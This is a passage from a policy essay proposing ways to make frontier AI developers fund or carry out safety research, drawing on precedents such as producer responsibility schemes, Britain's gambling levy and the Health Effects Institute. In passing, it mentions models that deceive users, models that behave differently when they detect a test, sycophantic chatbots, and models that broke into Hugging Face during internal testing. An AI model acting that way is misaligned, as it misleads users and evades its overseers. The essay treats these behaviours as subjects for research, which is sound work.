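Britain now grades packaging red, amber or green. The government planned to charge red packaging 1.2 times the basic rate in 2026, rising to twice the basic rate by 2028. At the 2025 rate for plastic, doubling the charge would add 1.3 pence to the cost of each red tray. The ready-meal company would then save money by switching to a tray charged at the basic rate, as long as the new tray cost less than 1.3 pence more.

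That might be enough to change a tray, but a phone maker is unlikely to redesign a €600 phone to save a few cents. *Modulated Fees for Extended Producer Responsibility Schemes* (Laubinger et al., OECD, 2021) found that fees are often small compared with the price of the product, which limits their effect on design.

The EU is nonetheless extending fee modulation. Its new packaging regulation has applied directly in every member state since 12 August 2026, according to *Extended producer responsibility* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS). The regulation will eventually tie producers' fees to their packaging's recyclability grades.

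### More recycling, little redesign

Collection and recycling generally rose after countries introduced EPR. The OECD's *Extended Producer Responsibility* (2016) counted about 400 schemes worldwide and concluded that they had raised recycling rates and moved costs from taxpayers to producers. Many countries also taxed landfill or set recycling targets in the same years, so not all of the increase is due to EPR.

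Results also vary widely. The consultancy BIO by Deloitte compared 36 European schemes for the European Commission in *Development of Guidance on Extended Producer Responsibility* (2014). Packaging schemes recycled between 29% and 84% of the waste, and battery schemes collected between 5% and 72%. The best schemes were mostly not the most expensive, which suggests that raising a lot of money does not guarantee a good result.

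Electronics schemes have done worse against their targets. Since 2019, EU countries have had to collect 65% of the weight of electronics sold in an average recent year, but in 2021 the EU collected only about 46%. The shortfall is partly due to basing the target on sales, because people keep their appliances for years and buy more than they throw away. But many old devices also sit in drawers or go to scrap dealers who don't report them.

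There is much less evidence that EPR changes how companies design products. The OECD's 2016 review found less effect on design than governments had hoped. In the EU, producers paid for more recycling but also sold more packaging. Packaging waste grew from about 157 kilograms per person in 2011 to about 189 in 2021, when most member states already had EPR for packaging, and then fell to about 178 by 2023.

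Germany had better early results. It made producers responsible for packaging in 1991, with fees based on material and weight, and packaging use by households and small businesses fell by roughly 13% per person by 1998. Companies mostly responded to what the fees measured, by making packaging lighter or leaving some of it out. Some of the lightest packaging, such as pouches of layered plastic and foil, is also among the hardest to recycle.

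Pooling explains much of the weak effect on design. Suppose a television maker has 5% of the market and could spend 50 cents per set on a design that costs €2 less to recycle. If every producer pays the same fee per set, the new design lowers that fee by only 10 cents, because most of the savings go to competitors. The company would spend 50 cents to save 10, so it keeps the old design.

Under individual responsibility, each producer pays for recycling its own products, so the company would save the full €2. But someone has to pick out its televisions from a pile of old sets. If sorting costs €3 per set, it costs more than the better design saves. A television may also last ten years, and a manager choosing a design today may not care much about a bill that far off.

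Tojo (2004), in *Extended Producer Responsibility as a Driver for Design Change*, suggests concrete ways to make individual responsibility work. Japan's law on large home appliances comes fairly close to individual responsibility. Manufacturers must take back their own brands, and they formed two groups that run competing networks of recycling plants. Some manufacturers have sent designers to the plants to see which parts are difficult to remove. Japan can do this partly because the law covers only a few kinds of large appliance, which are easy to tell apart by brand, but the same approach would be impractical for products such as yoghurt pots.

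Pooling should be less of a problem in frontier AI. With five equal developers, one that improved its design would get a fifth of the saving, rather than a twentieth. Nobody would have to sort old models by brand either, since researchers normally know whose model they are studying.

### Drugs in the sewage

The EU's revised Urban Wastewater Treatment Directive, which took effect in January 2025, applies EPR to pollution that is harder to collect than trays or televisions and much closer to diffuse AI harm. People excrete part of the medicines they take and wash off shampoo and sun cream. Traces reach rivers, where they can harm wildlife even at low concentrations, and nobody can tell which company's product caused which harm.

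Ordinary sewage treatment doesn't remove these micropollutants well, so the directive requires an extra stage, called quaternary treatment, at plants serving more than 150,000 people and at smaller plants in areas at risk. A fifth of the large plants must have it by the end of 2033 and all of them by 2045. Producers of medicines and cosmetics must pay at least 80% of the cost. The European Commission put the total cost at about €1.2 billion a year by 2040, according to the European Parliament's *Implementation of the Urban Wastewater Treatment Directive (UWWTD)* (2026).

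The Commission justified the charge with an estimate of "toxic load", which weights the amount of each substance by how poisonous it is. Medicines and cosmetics accounted for about 92% of the toxic load from micropollutants. The producers' share of the bill is a little lower than that, and the public can pay the rest.

Producers shouldn't have to pay for harmless products, so the directive exempts products whose ingredients break down quickly in water. The exemption gives companies a reason to develop less persistent ingredients, but it does little for makers of generic medicines, which supply nearly 70% of the medicines dispensed in the EU. A generic must contain the same active ingredient as the original, so its maker can't switch to a cleaner one. A start-up that builds its product on another company's AI model is in a similar position.

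The industries dispute the estimate. Cosmetics Europe's *Advocate General rejects targeting of pharmaceuticals and cosmetics sectors as sole funders* (2026) cites independent studies that put the cosmetics share of micropollution at 1–2%, compared with the official 26%. EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, says its members will pay a fair share but objects that the directive ignores other sources of pollution. It also warns that the directive could cause medicine shortages, because drug companies often sell at prices fixed years ahead and would have to absorb the cost.

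Some of these complaints have support outside the industry. German and Spanish authorities have estimated costs several times higher than the Commission's. But the Commission's own research centre studied the costs again in December 2025 and largely confirmed the original figures. Local authorities and wastewater operators from ten countries backed the scheme in VKU's *Calling for a swift implementation of the Urban Wastewater Treatment Directive* (2025). They have an interest in the scheme, since they or their customers would otherwise have to pay. The signatories include Polish representatives, although Poland's government is suing to get rid of the scheme.

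Industry groups also sued, but in February 2026 the EU's General Court rejected their cases because they had no right to bring them. It therefore did not examine whether the scheme was lawful (EU Reporter, *Industry groups continue to fight Wastewater Treatment Directive despite court setback*, 2026). Several drug companies appealed in May (Clifford Chance, *ECJ Proceedings*, 2026). That month an Irish judge also referred questions about the scheme to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, after drug industry associations challenged Ireland's plans to apply it (McCann FitzGerald, *Is the polluter paying?*).

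Poland's case has gone further because a member state doesn't have to show that a law affects it directly. Poland argues that charging only two industries breaches the polluter-pays and equal-treatment principles, and that the cost is disproportionate, as Cuatrecasas' *The impact of Wastewater Directive on pharmaceuticals and cosmetics* reports. On 3 September 2026 Juliane Kokott, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice, recommended annulling the provisions that make the two industries pay. EFPIA says Kokott found serious flaws in the calculation of toxic load and no scientifically sound comparison with other sources of pollution. The Court often follows such advice but doesn't have to, and its judgment should come in 2027, according to Redacción Médica's *Europa activa salvaguardas a medicamentos ante la Directiva de Aguas* (2026).

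Political support for the producers' obligations has meanwhile weakened. In June 2026 the European Parliament called for a new assessment by the end of the year and for the obligations to be suspended until it is finished. The same resolution supports carrying out the directive on time, which is hard to reconcile with a suspension. *EU lawmakers back wastewater cleanup rules suspension in right-wing alliance* (Weizman and Chiappa, 2026) describes the vote as symbolic. The Commission still considers its cost estimate robust, but on 25 November it opened a consultation on an exemption for the drug industry, according to *Bruselas abre la consulta para fijar la exención de la industria farmacéutica* (Redacción Médica, 2026).

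In the Polish case, Kokott objected, as EFPIA reports it, to the evidence for singling out these industries. Her objection would not prevent the EU from charging polluters whose share it had properly established. A European law that made frontier developers pay 80% of the cost of AI safety research would likewise need good evidence for leaving out cloud companies, chip makers and the businesses that deploy models. The evidence on sewage is far better than anything available for AI, because chemists can measure what is in the water. A charge on AI developers would be easier to defend if the legislature based it on who can reduce the risk, or set a modest rate that didn't depend on a precise share of the harm. American courts would probably ask for less evidence, since they rarely strike down a tax for falling on one industry.

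### An EPR law for AI

Under such a law, the producer could be the first company to release a frontier model in a country. A foreign developer would have to appoint a local representative. Another company that modified the model heavily might become a producer too. EU guidance on AI already treats a company as the provider of a new model if its modifications use more than a third of the original training compute.

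Each developer would register its models and report training compute or revenue instead of tonnage. It would pay a fee to a joint organisation, which would commission research from universities and independent laboratories. If the research plan cost $1 billion a year and one developer had 40% of the reported compute, its fee would be $400 million. The government would approve the plan and check the accounts.

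The developer's duty would continue after release, as a fridge maker's does after sale. If users discovered two years later that a model deceived them in certain situations, its developer would still have to help pay for a study of the cause. The developer might also have to keep a retired model available to researchers. The duty could reasonably last longer for open-weight models, because other people may keep running them long after the developer has lost interest.

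Fees would be hard to adjust for how dangerous each model is, because experts can't agree on that. It would be easier to give a discount to developers that let outside researchers examine a model's internal workings and training data. This would lower the cost of research, much as a clear plastic tray lowers the cost of sorting recycling, and an auditor could check whether the developer had granted access.

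A duty that starts at release would miss models that are still inside the company. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested inside OpenAI, so a law that copied packaging rules would not have covered them. AI companies also use their most capable models internally before they sell them, if they sell them at all. To cover such models, the duty would have to begin with training, where the comparison with putting a product on the market no longer helps.

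Progress in AI safety is also harder to measure than recycling. A regulator can calculate a recycling rate by comparing the tonnes of glass that companies sold with the tonnes that were recycled. Nobody has an equivalent rate for AI safety, and a developer may release just one model and run it for hundreds of millions of people. A regulator could easily track research spending or the number of papers published, but a research body could meet targets for either without making any model safer.

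The wastewater scheme shows that EPR can, in principle, work without collecting the original product. Engineers already know how to remove drug residues from water with ozone or activated carbon, so producers pay for existing equipment, and inspectors can test the water afterwards. An AI fund would pay mostly for research to find safety methods that work.

### The companies' own plan

In September 2026 the press reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic were also arguing that month for safety standards that industry would develop alongside government oversight. The two companies said this could reduce cybersecurity risks while avoiding a race to the bottom.

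Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a more detailed proposal on 14 July. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that he modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by their fees. Industry would also fund the AI version, which would answer to the federal government. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), it would start with voluntary reviews of models before release, which could later become a condition for selling them.

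A standards body funded by companies resembles a producer responsibility organisation because its members share the cost of serving a public purpose. But a standards body checks whether a model is acceptable, while a producer responsibility organisation pays for work that its members are responsible for. A standards body would still need some research, since nobody can write a good test for deception without understanding how models deceive. It could leave harder questions, such as how to train a model that has no tendency to deceive, to others.

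The Frontier Model Forum is closer to EPR in one respect, because advancing safety research is among its core objectives, according to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. But its members have no legal duty to fund that research, and a company that leaves owes nothing, whereas a packaging producer that leaves its organisation must join another or collect its own waste. That legal duty keeps the money coming in. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* (2026) similarly argues that the standards AI companies have offered to governments should be enforceable.

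### When producers run the fund

Critics of producer responsibility organisations say that the producers who fund them run them in their own interest. The board consists largely of companies that want low fees, so it tends to meet the target as cheaply as possible. If the target is in tonnes, the organisation can easily reach it with heavy glass and clean cardboard from warehouses, while crisp packets go to the incinerator. It also has little reason to promote refillable bottles, because they might reduce its members' sales of new ones.

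Large companies can also use such a body against competitors. In 2001 the European Commission found that Germany's packaging organisation had abused its dominant position by charging companies its full fee even for packaging that other firms collected, and European courts later upheld the decision. Bad management is another risk. In 2008 the French public learned that the country's packaging organisation, Eco-Emballages, had put tens of millions of euros into risky offshore funds.

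AI developers would have an even stronger interest in what their organisation did. A recycling contract can cost a recycling organisation's members money, but it is unlikely to embarrass them. A safety research project could show that a member's best model is unsafe to release. The board could avoid such a finding by not funding the project. It could instead fund research on how to stop customers from misusing models, which is useful and also good for business.

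Producers do have a case for running these bodies themselves. They know their products, they have a reason to avoid wasteful spending, and a government that controlled the fund might spend it on something else. Germany's producers built a nationwide collection system within a few years. AI developers also know things about their models that no official knows, and a research programme designed without them could easily study problems the developers had already solved.

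Governments have tried to keep the producers' expertise while limiting their control. EU rules from 2018 make producer responsibility organisations publish their owners, their fees and how they choose waste contractors, and require regular independent audits. Fees must not exceed the cost of providing the service efficiently. After the Eco-Emballages affair, France put a non-voting state representative on the boards of its producer organisations. Industry has less control at FINRA, where public members outnumber industry members on the board and a federal agency must approve most rule changes.

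Countries can also let several organisations compete for producers' business, and EPRS identifies the choice between competition and monopoly as one of the trade-offs facing EU lawmakers. Competition may lower the price of collecting a tonne of glass, and an inspector can still check the work by weighing the glass. It would probably be a mistake for AI safety research, because a developer could join whichever organisation funded the research least likely to embarrass it. A single organisation would be safer if independent scientists chose the projects, researchers could publish without the developers' permission, and the law guaranteed access to the models. Developers could advise on which experiments were practical but not vote on which ones to fund.

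## A duty to pay: levies that fund research by others

A government that doesn't trust developers to run a research fund can charge them a levy and let someone else spend the money. A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry, and the law reserves the money it raises for a stated purpose. Britain charges gambling companies a levy, partly to pay for research on gambling harm. No country seems to charge AI developers a levy for safety research, so a legislature would have to design one largely from scratch.

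### What to charge

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage a harmful activity, to move money to people who bear AI's costs, or to pay for oversight. A tax meant to change behaviour should fall as close as possible to the harmful activity, while one meant to raise money can fall on revenue or profit. Faivre and Cen count public research infrastructure among the things oversight needs, so a research levy fits mainly under the third reason.

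Governments usually tax companies on their profits, but that wouldn't work well for a safety research levy. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so a levy on profit would have raised nothing. A levy of 1% of revenue would have raised about $100 million, more than the British AI Security Institute's annual budget, and would have increased OpenAI's loss by less than 1%.

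Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Google and Meta make large profits, mostly from advertising, so a profit levy would mainly tax their ad sales and collect nothing from the other three companies. Faivre and Cen suggest that taxes on unusually high profits may suit the risks from large models, but these taxes would also collect nothing from those three until they made money.

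A levy on revenue would be easier to charge, but the law would have to define revenue. If a cloud company sells $100 of access to a model and passes $70 on to the developer, the levy could count either figure as the developer's revenue. Google would have to work out how much of its search revenue comes from AI. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A company would owe nothing for a risky model it used only internally, but a lot for a low-risk chatbot it sold to millions of people.

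A charge on training compute would cover the internal model. At $10 million for every 10^26 operations, a training run of 5×10^26 operations would cost an extra $50 million, whether or not the company released the result. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* objects that such a tax discourages the training that makes models better, and that it raises less money as training grows more efficient. People who worry about capable models may not mind the first effect. The second is a problem because developers can train a model of the same capability, and presumably the same danger, with less compute every year. A compute charge would also fall on safety experiments unless the law exempted them.

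Several American politicians would rather tax tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write and that developers use to bill customers. Representative Greg Casar proposed a token tax in September 2026. In a *New York Times* interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, he said the bill measures both tokens and AI revenue so companies can't avoid the tax by changing how they count. But Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on tokens that customers buy does not cover the training of new models.

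Another possible base is development spending. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, identifies the largest developers partly by their "AI-related development expenditures". A levy on that spending would apply even to a company that had no customers yet. At 0.5%, a developer that spent $20 billion a year would owe $100 million. But the bill's definition includes spending on security and evaluation, so a developer that tested its models more thoroughly would owe more. If the levy exempted that spending, companies would try to classify as much of their budgets as they could as security or evaluation.

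Revenue is probably the best base for a levy that supports a research fund, because accountants already audit it and it gives a steady income. The law could add a minimum charge for anyone who trains a model above a compute threshold, so that developers without sales would still pay something. In Brookings' *Future tax policy*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood also prefer to tax AI services when people buy them rather than tax the equipment behind them, because a tax on equipment deters investment.

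A low charge on revenue would do little to slow AI development. The Tax Policy Center says every AI tax faces a trade-off, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use also reduces its own revenue. A low charge suits a research fund, which needs continuing revenue, but anyone who wants to slow development would need another policy.

### Setting the rate and protecting the money

The legislature can set the levy rate from the cost of a research plan, without first estimating the harm from each model. If frontier developers together earn $150 billion a year and the plan costs $600 million, the rate is 0.4%.

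Public figures have suggested much higher rates for other purposes. According to The AI Daily Brief, Dario Amodei of Anthropic floated a 3% levy on revenue from the use of models, and Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo proposed a 10% surcharge on tokens to help displaced workers. At 3%, OpenAI would have owed $300 million for the third quarter. Safety researchers probably couldn't make good use of several times that much every quarter, at least at first, so it would make sense to start with a low rate and raise it as the field grew.

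A safety research levy would have to compete with more popular uses of the money, such as helping laid-off workers, who attract more sympathy than laboratories that study deception in language models. Senator Mark Kelly wants to tax technology companies to pay for an "AI Horizon Fund" that would address job losses (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, 2026). Casar's token tax would pay for housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden has proposed a tax on the gross receipts of data centre operators, and thinks helping people whom AI harms economically should be a priority (Thomson Reuters, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*).

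The law therefore has to specify where the money goes. When American tobacco companies settled with 46 states in 1998, they agreed to pay at least $206 billion over 25 years. The settlement let the states spend the money as they liked, and many used most of it to cover budget shortfalls rather than to help people stop smoking. Even money reserved for one purpose can be diverted. In 1926 Winston Churchill, then chancellor, took part of the money in Britain's road fund, which Pigou cited as a precedent, and used it for general spending.

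A government can also reserve a levy's money for research and then cut its ordinary research budget by the same amount. A legislature could guard against this by requiring the government to maintain its existing research spending. Faivre and Cen add that reserving money makes it harder to move when needs change. The fund should at least be able to carry unspent money into the next year, so that it doesn't have to pay for poor projects before the year ends.

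They also warn that AI companies have the money and expertise to shape a tax in their own favour, such as by winning exemptions, and that firms may move taxable activities abroad. Taxing sales in the country, wherever the developer trains its models, would reduce the benefit of moving. Lobbying is harder to prevent, but a short law with one rate and few exemptions gives lobbyists fewer provisions to influence than one with discounts for good results on safety tests. Faivre and Cen consider such discounts possible but easy to game.

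### Bookmakers who could give £1

Britain's gambling licences used to require companies to give money each year towards research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm, but let them choose the amount, and some gave as little as £1. Most of the money went to a charity, GambleAware, which distributed it. In 2005 Parliament gave ministers the power to impose a compulsory levy, but they didn't use it for nearly twenty years.

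The levy finally began in April 2025. Companies pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep from customers' bets after paying out winnings. Online casinos and bookmakers pay the top rate, while betting shops pay 0.5%. The Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, collects the money. Ministers expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year. Half of the money goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research.

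The research share is roughly £20 million a year. Most of it goes to UK Research and Innovation, the public body that funds much of the research at British universities, and gambling companies have no say over which projects it chooses. Some academics had refused companies' voluntary donations because a company that disliked a finding could give less the following year.

It is too early to judge the research. The levy has made every licensed company pay by a published formula, which two decades of asking companies to pay voluntarily had not achieved. The change also caused some disruption, as GambleAware closed in 2026 and several treatment charities complained that they didn't know whether their funding would continue.

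AI safety funding resembles Britain's old voluntary system for gambling. OpenAI chose to give £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, less than a tenth of what a 1% levy would have taken from it in one quarter. When British legislators introduced a levy, they set higher rates for online gambling, partly because it is more closely associated with harm, without calculating the harm from each slot machine. An AI law could similarly charge a higher rate to developers above a certain compute threshold.

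### Carmakers and dirty air

The Health Effects Institute, in Boston, has studied air pollution since 1980 with money from both the regulator and the industry it regulates. In a typical year, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the world's carmakers have each paid about half of its core budget, or roughly $5 million apiece. Both needed research that the other side would believe. If carmakers had paid for all of it, environmental groups would have dismissed any reassuring result, and carmakers tended to distrust studies from the EPA.

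The institute has one committee of scientists pick the projects and follow their progress. A second committee, which had no part in that choice, reviews the results and writes a commentary. The institute then publishes the results and the commentary, whatever the study found.

The institute's best-known work checked another team's research. In 1993 a Harvard team reported that adults in the dirtiest of six American cities were 26% more likely to die during the study than those in the cleanest, after allowing for smoking and other differences. The EPA relied on this when it set limits on fine particles in 1997, and industry groups demanded to see the data. Harvard asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis, which carmakers helped pay for. The new team went back to the original records, tried many alternative methods and in 2000 reported a figure of 28%, which supported stricter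 rules.

The institute has also published corrections that went the other way. In 2002 researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that a default setting in their statistical software had distorted a large institute-funded study of daily deaths. In the institute's 2003 report on the problem, the estimated effect of particles on deaths fell by about half.

German carmakers later paid for research without any such partner. In 2014 a group funded by Volkswagen, Daimler and BMW hired scientists in New Mexico to expose ten monkeys to diesel exhaust, hoping to show that modern diesels were clean. Volkswagen supplied a car with software that reduced its emissions during laboratory tests. The scientists apparently did not know about the software, so their honesty could not prevent the test from being rigged. The companies apologised after *The New York Times* revealed the experiment in 2018.

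An AI research body could copy most of the institute's rules, but it would find it harder to get data. Anyone can measure outdoor air, but researchers can examine an unreleased model only with the developer's permission or under a law that requires access. The institute's budget depends on both sponsors' continued support. A compulsory levy would prevent developers from withdrawing their funding from an AI version, though a government could still repeal the levy.

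### BP's half-billion dollars

In May 2010, while oil was still pouring from its well in the Gulf of Mexico, BP promised $500 million over ten years for independent research on the spill. The sum was large for marine science but less than 1% of the more than $65 billion the disaster eventually cost the company.

BP gave out some money quickly, then slowed after the White House pressed it to consult the governors of the Gulf states. In March 2011, BP agreed on the rules with the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, a partnership of those states. A board of 20 scientists ran the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative, with BP and the alliance each appointing half. Rita Colwell, a former head of the National Science Foundation, chaired the board. Outside experts reviewed the proposals. Researchers could publish without BP's approval and had to make their data public.

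By the time it ended in 2020, the programme had produced more than 1,500 scientific papers. Some were awkward for BP, including work that found a good deal of the oil had sunk to the sea floor, where cleanup crews couldn't reach it. The number of papers doesn't show how useful they were, but it is hard to find signs that BP's money biased the research in its favour.

In July 2010 the *Press-Register*, a newspaper in Mobile, Alabama, reported that BP was also hiring university scientists to help defend it against claims over the spill, on terms that could stop them from publishing their data for three years. BP was therefore paying for both open and secret research in the same waters, under different contracts. A law on AI research should probably specify rights to publish and share data instead of leaving them to each grant agreement.

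BP appointed half the board, which seems a large share for the company responsible for the spill. The arrangement worked fairly well, perhaps because the appointees were respected scientists with reputations to protect and were under close scrutiny. It may also have helped that BP had much less at stake in the research than in the lawsuits, which drew on a separate government assessment of the damage. An AI developer may have its next product at stake in the research it funds. The timing was also a problem, because the money arrived only after the well had blown out.

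### How a sponsor changes the answer

Companies that pay for research tend to get results they like. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded ones were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Companies may test products that are more likely to work, which could explain some of the gap.

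The company-funded studies did not generally look worse by the usual measures of quality. A company can run its trials well and still make its drug look good by comparing it with a weak alternative or by not publishing disappointing results. An AI developer could similarly get a good result by carefully testing for a danger that its model does not pose.

Reviews of past research leave more room for opinion, and their conclusions can differ widely between authors with and without industry ties. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. They found that 94% of the reviews by authors with links to the tobacco industry concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the rest.

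A research fund can also avoid the main question, as the tobacco industry's did. From 1954, tobacco companies paid for what became the Council for Tobacco Research, which spent hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it on the basic biology of disease rather than on whether cigarettes caused it. Industry lawyers picked some of the projects. Much of the science was sound, and it let the companies say for decades that more research was needed. An AI fund controlled by developers could likewise support years of respectable work on minor faults.

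Disclosure rules help readers judge a paper, but they don't change what the sponsor chose to study. There is better evidence for making researchers state in advance what they will measure. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome before they began, 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed over that period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

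Researchers could likewise register a test of whether a model deceives its users, and publish the result however it came out. Registering tests would be less useful for exploratory work, such as looking inside a model to see what its parts do, because nobody knows beforehand what there is to find.

A compulsory levy removes the most direct pressure, because a developer owes the same amount whether a paper damages or flatters it. But researchers may still hope to work for a developer one day, and many already have friends there. The public body that spends the levy may also be biased, because its budget is easier to defend if AI looks dangerous. It would therefore be sensible to have a separate committee check the results, as the Health Effects Institute does, and to include some scientists who doubt the risks.

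### What New York will charge for

New York will make AI developers pay a compulsory charge connected with safety under its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the act's compute and revenue thresholds match those of California's SB 53. Developers above both thresholds must publish a safety framework and send a new state office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

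The developers also pay for the office. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* divides the cost of administering the law among them in "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has paid. If the office cost $10 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would owe $2 million. That is about 0.005% of OpenAI's annual sales at its third-quarter rate of revenue.

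This money pays for oversight. The office may learn a good deal from the reports it reads, but the law doesn't let it charge developers for a university's study of why models deceive people. Still, New York has already identified the companies and decided that they can't operate without paying, so a legislature that wanted a research levy could add it to the same charge.

Faivre and Cen cite the fees that tobacco companies pay to the US Food and Drug Administration as a precedent for charging AI companies. Those fees total $712 million a year, and the agency has spent part of the money on research, including a long-running study of smoking and health among tens of thousands of people.

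Federal proposals are more modest. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers only enough to cover the cost of registering them. The largest would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety measures, but this again checks only one company's work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill gives the new federal office many duties but authorises no money for it. According to ArcaMax, an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for three years for the government's existing AI testing centre, plus the fees from licensing the outside organisations.

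The FRONTIER Act could also leave New York's charge with little to fund. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would stop states from imposing their own new duties on frontier developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, and it names the RAISE Act as one of the bill's targets. Those duties don't include a levy for research, so a state levy might survive, though developers would surely argue otherwise.

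California's SB 53 imposes no comparable charge. It provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, that could support safety research, but only if the legislature or donors pay for it. In Britain, a parliamentary committee asked the government in 2024 to consider "a one-off or recurring industry levy" to help the regulators that deal with AI, according to LBC's *AI regulators in UK are ‘under-resourced’, warns science committee chairman*. That levy, too, would have funded regulators rather than researchers.

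### Paying the developers instead

Some people who want more safety research would give companies money for it. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* argues for rewards such as tax credits and government contracts for safe systems, in the hope that American companies will compete on safety as Volvo did. Rewards are easier to pass than levies when legislators don't want to burden their own country's companies in a race with China.

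The most concrete plan is *AI Security Tax Incentive*, in which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a 25% tax credit for research on AI safety and security. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings with sensitive details removed, and maintain a public policy on how it manages risk. The credit would expire after ten years. It covers eight areas, including data privacy and bias, so it would also reward work that is not safety research in the sense used here. The group pressed Republicans to include the credit in their 2025 budget bill, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025), but the law Congress passed that July did not contain it.

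The effect of a 25% credit depends on which spending it covers. Suppose a developer spent $500 million on qualifying research last year and $520 million this year. If the credit covers all of this year's spending, taxpayers give up $130 million and may get only $20 million of additional research. If it covers only the increase, they give up $5 million. But then each extra dollar the company spends this year earns it 25 cents and raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which can reduce next year's credit by 25 cents. The first federal research credit, enacted in 1981, had a milder version of this flaw, and Congress changed the formula in 1989.

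Like a profit levy, an ordinary tax credit does little when a company has no profit to tax. OpenAI would have to save the credit for a profitable year unless the government paid it out in cash.

Tax credits seem to increase research. The economists Bronwyn Hall and John Van Reenen reviewed the evidence in 2000 and concluded that a dollar of research tax credit leads to about a dollar of extra research. A government could get about as much research by giving the dollar to a university. With a credit, though, the developer chooses what to study and can avoid any subject that might delay its next model.

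The polluter-pays principle began as a rule against subsidies like this one. A 25% credit makes taxpayers cover a quarter of the cost of controlling a risk that a company creates for profit. Defenders of the credit can point to the OECD's exception for research. The public also benefits if the company has to publish its results, because competitors and outside researchers can then use them.

The earlier example of a $150 million project shows when a credit would help. If the law charged developers for the risk they create, each of the five would save $100 million from the project. With a 25% credit, a developer acting alone would pay $112.5 million, which is more than it would save. With a 35% credit, it would pay $97.5 million and go ahead. If the law doesn't charge for risk, the developer saves nothing, and even a 90% credit leaves it $15 million worse off. A credit can make up for the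 benefit that goes to competitors, but it can't easily replace a developer's own financial reason to prevent harm.

In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. Anthropic's ratio seems somewhat smaller. By its figures, 6% of research compute goes to safety, so at most about 16 times as much goes to everything else. *Racing to Safety* proposes a credit for safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure products, and a rule closer to a charge, which takes tax benefits back from unsafe developers to fund public safety work. An earlier version, summarised on TaxProf Blog, included tax penalties that rise for companies that don't comply, with the proceeds going to public research.

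Making careless developers pay for part of the research is fairer to taxpayers than a credit alone. But the research budget would then depend on how many developers misbehave, so it would shrink just as the research began to improve their behavior. The tax authority would also need someone to identify the unsafe developers, which is part of what the research is supposed to do.

A levy with a partial discount would avoid both problems. For example, a developer that owed $400 million a year could take 50 cents off its bill for each dollar it gave to independent projects that a public body had approved, up to a quarter of the bill. If it gave $200 million, its levy would fall to $300 million. Research would then receive $500 million instead of $400 million, and taxpayers would pay none of it.

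## A duty to perform: ordering developers to do the research themselves

A levy can pay a university to study why AI models deceive people, but the university still needs a model to study. Some of the most useful experiments involve testing unreleased versions of a model or retraining it to see what changes. A legislature could avoid this problem by ordering developers to do the research themselves.

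### What a legislature could order

A regulator might impose a duty to answer a stated question, such as whether a developer's models behave differently when they detect a test. A duty to prove safety before sale is broader, because the developer must do whatever research it takes to convince the regulator that a model is safe enough. A minimum share requires the developer to devote at least a set fraction of its spending or computing power to safety, but lets it choose the projects.

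The regulator needs more expertise for some of these duties than for others. To ask a good question, it has to know enough to suspect a problem, but it doesn't have to know how to solve it. To judge a developer's proof that a model is safe, it needs staff who could have done much of the research themselves. Enforcing a minimum share mostly takes auditors, once somebody has defined what counts as safety.

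The developer always has the model, and usually much else the research requires. A regulator might ask, for example, whether training a chatbot on customers' ratings has made it tell people what they want to hear. To answer, researchers need the ratings, copies of the model saved during training, and enough chips to train it again without the ratings. The developer already has all of this, as well as the engineers who built the system. An outside team would have to negotiate for access and might spend months learning how the system works. The developer could also use the answer in its next model straight away.

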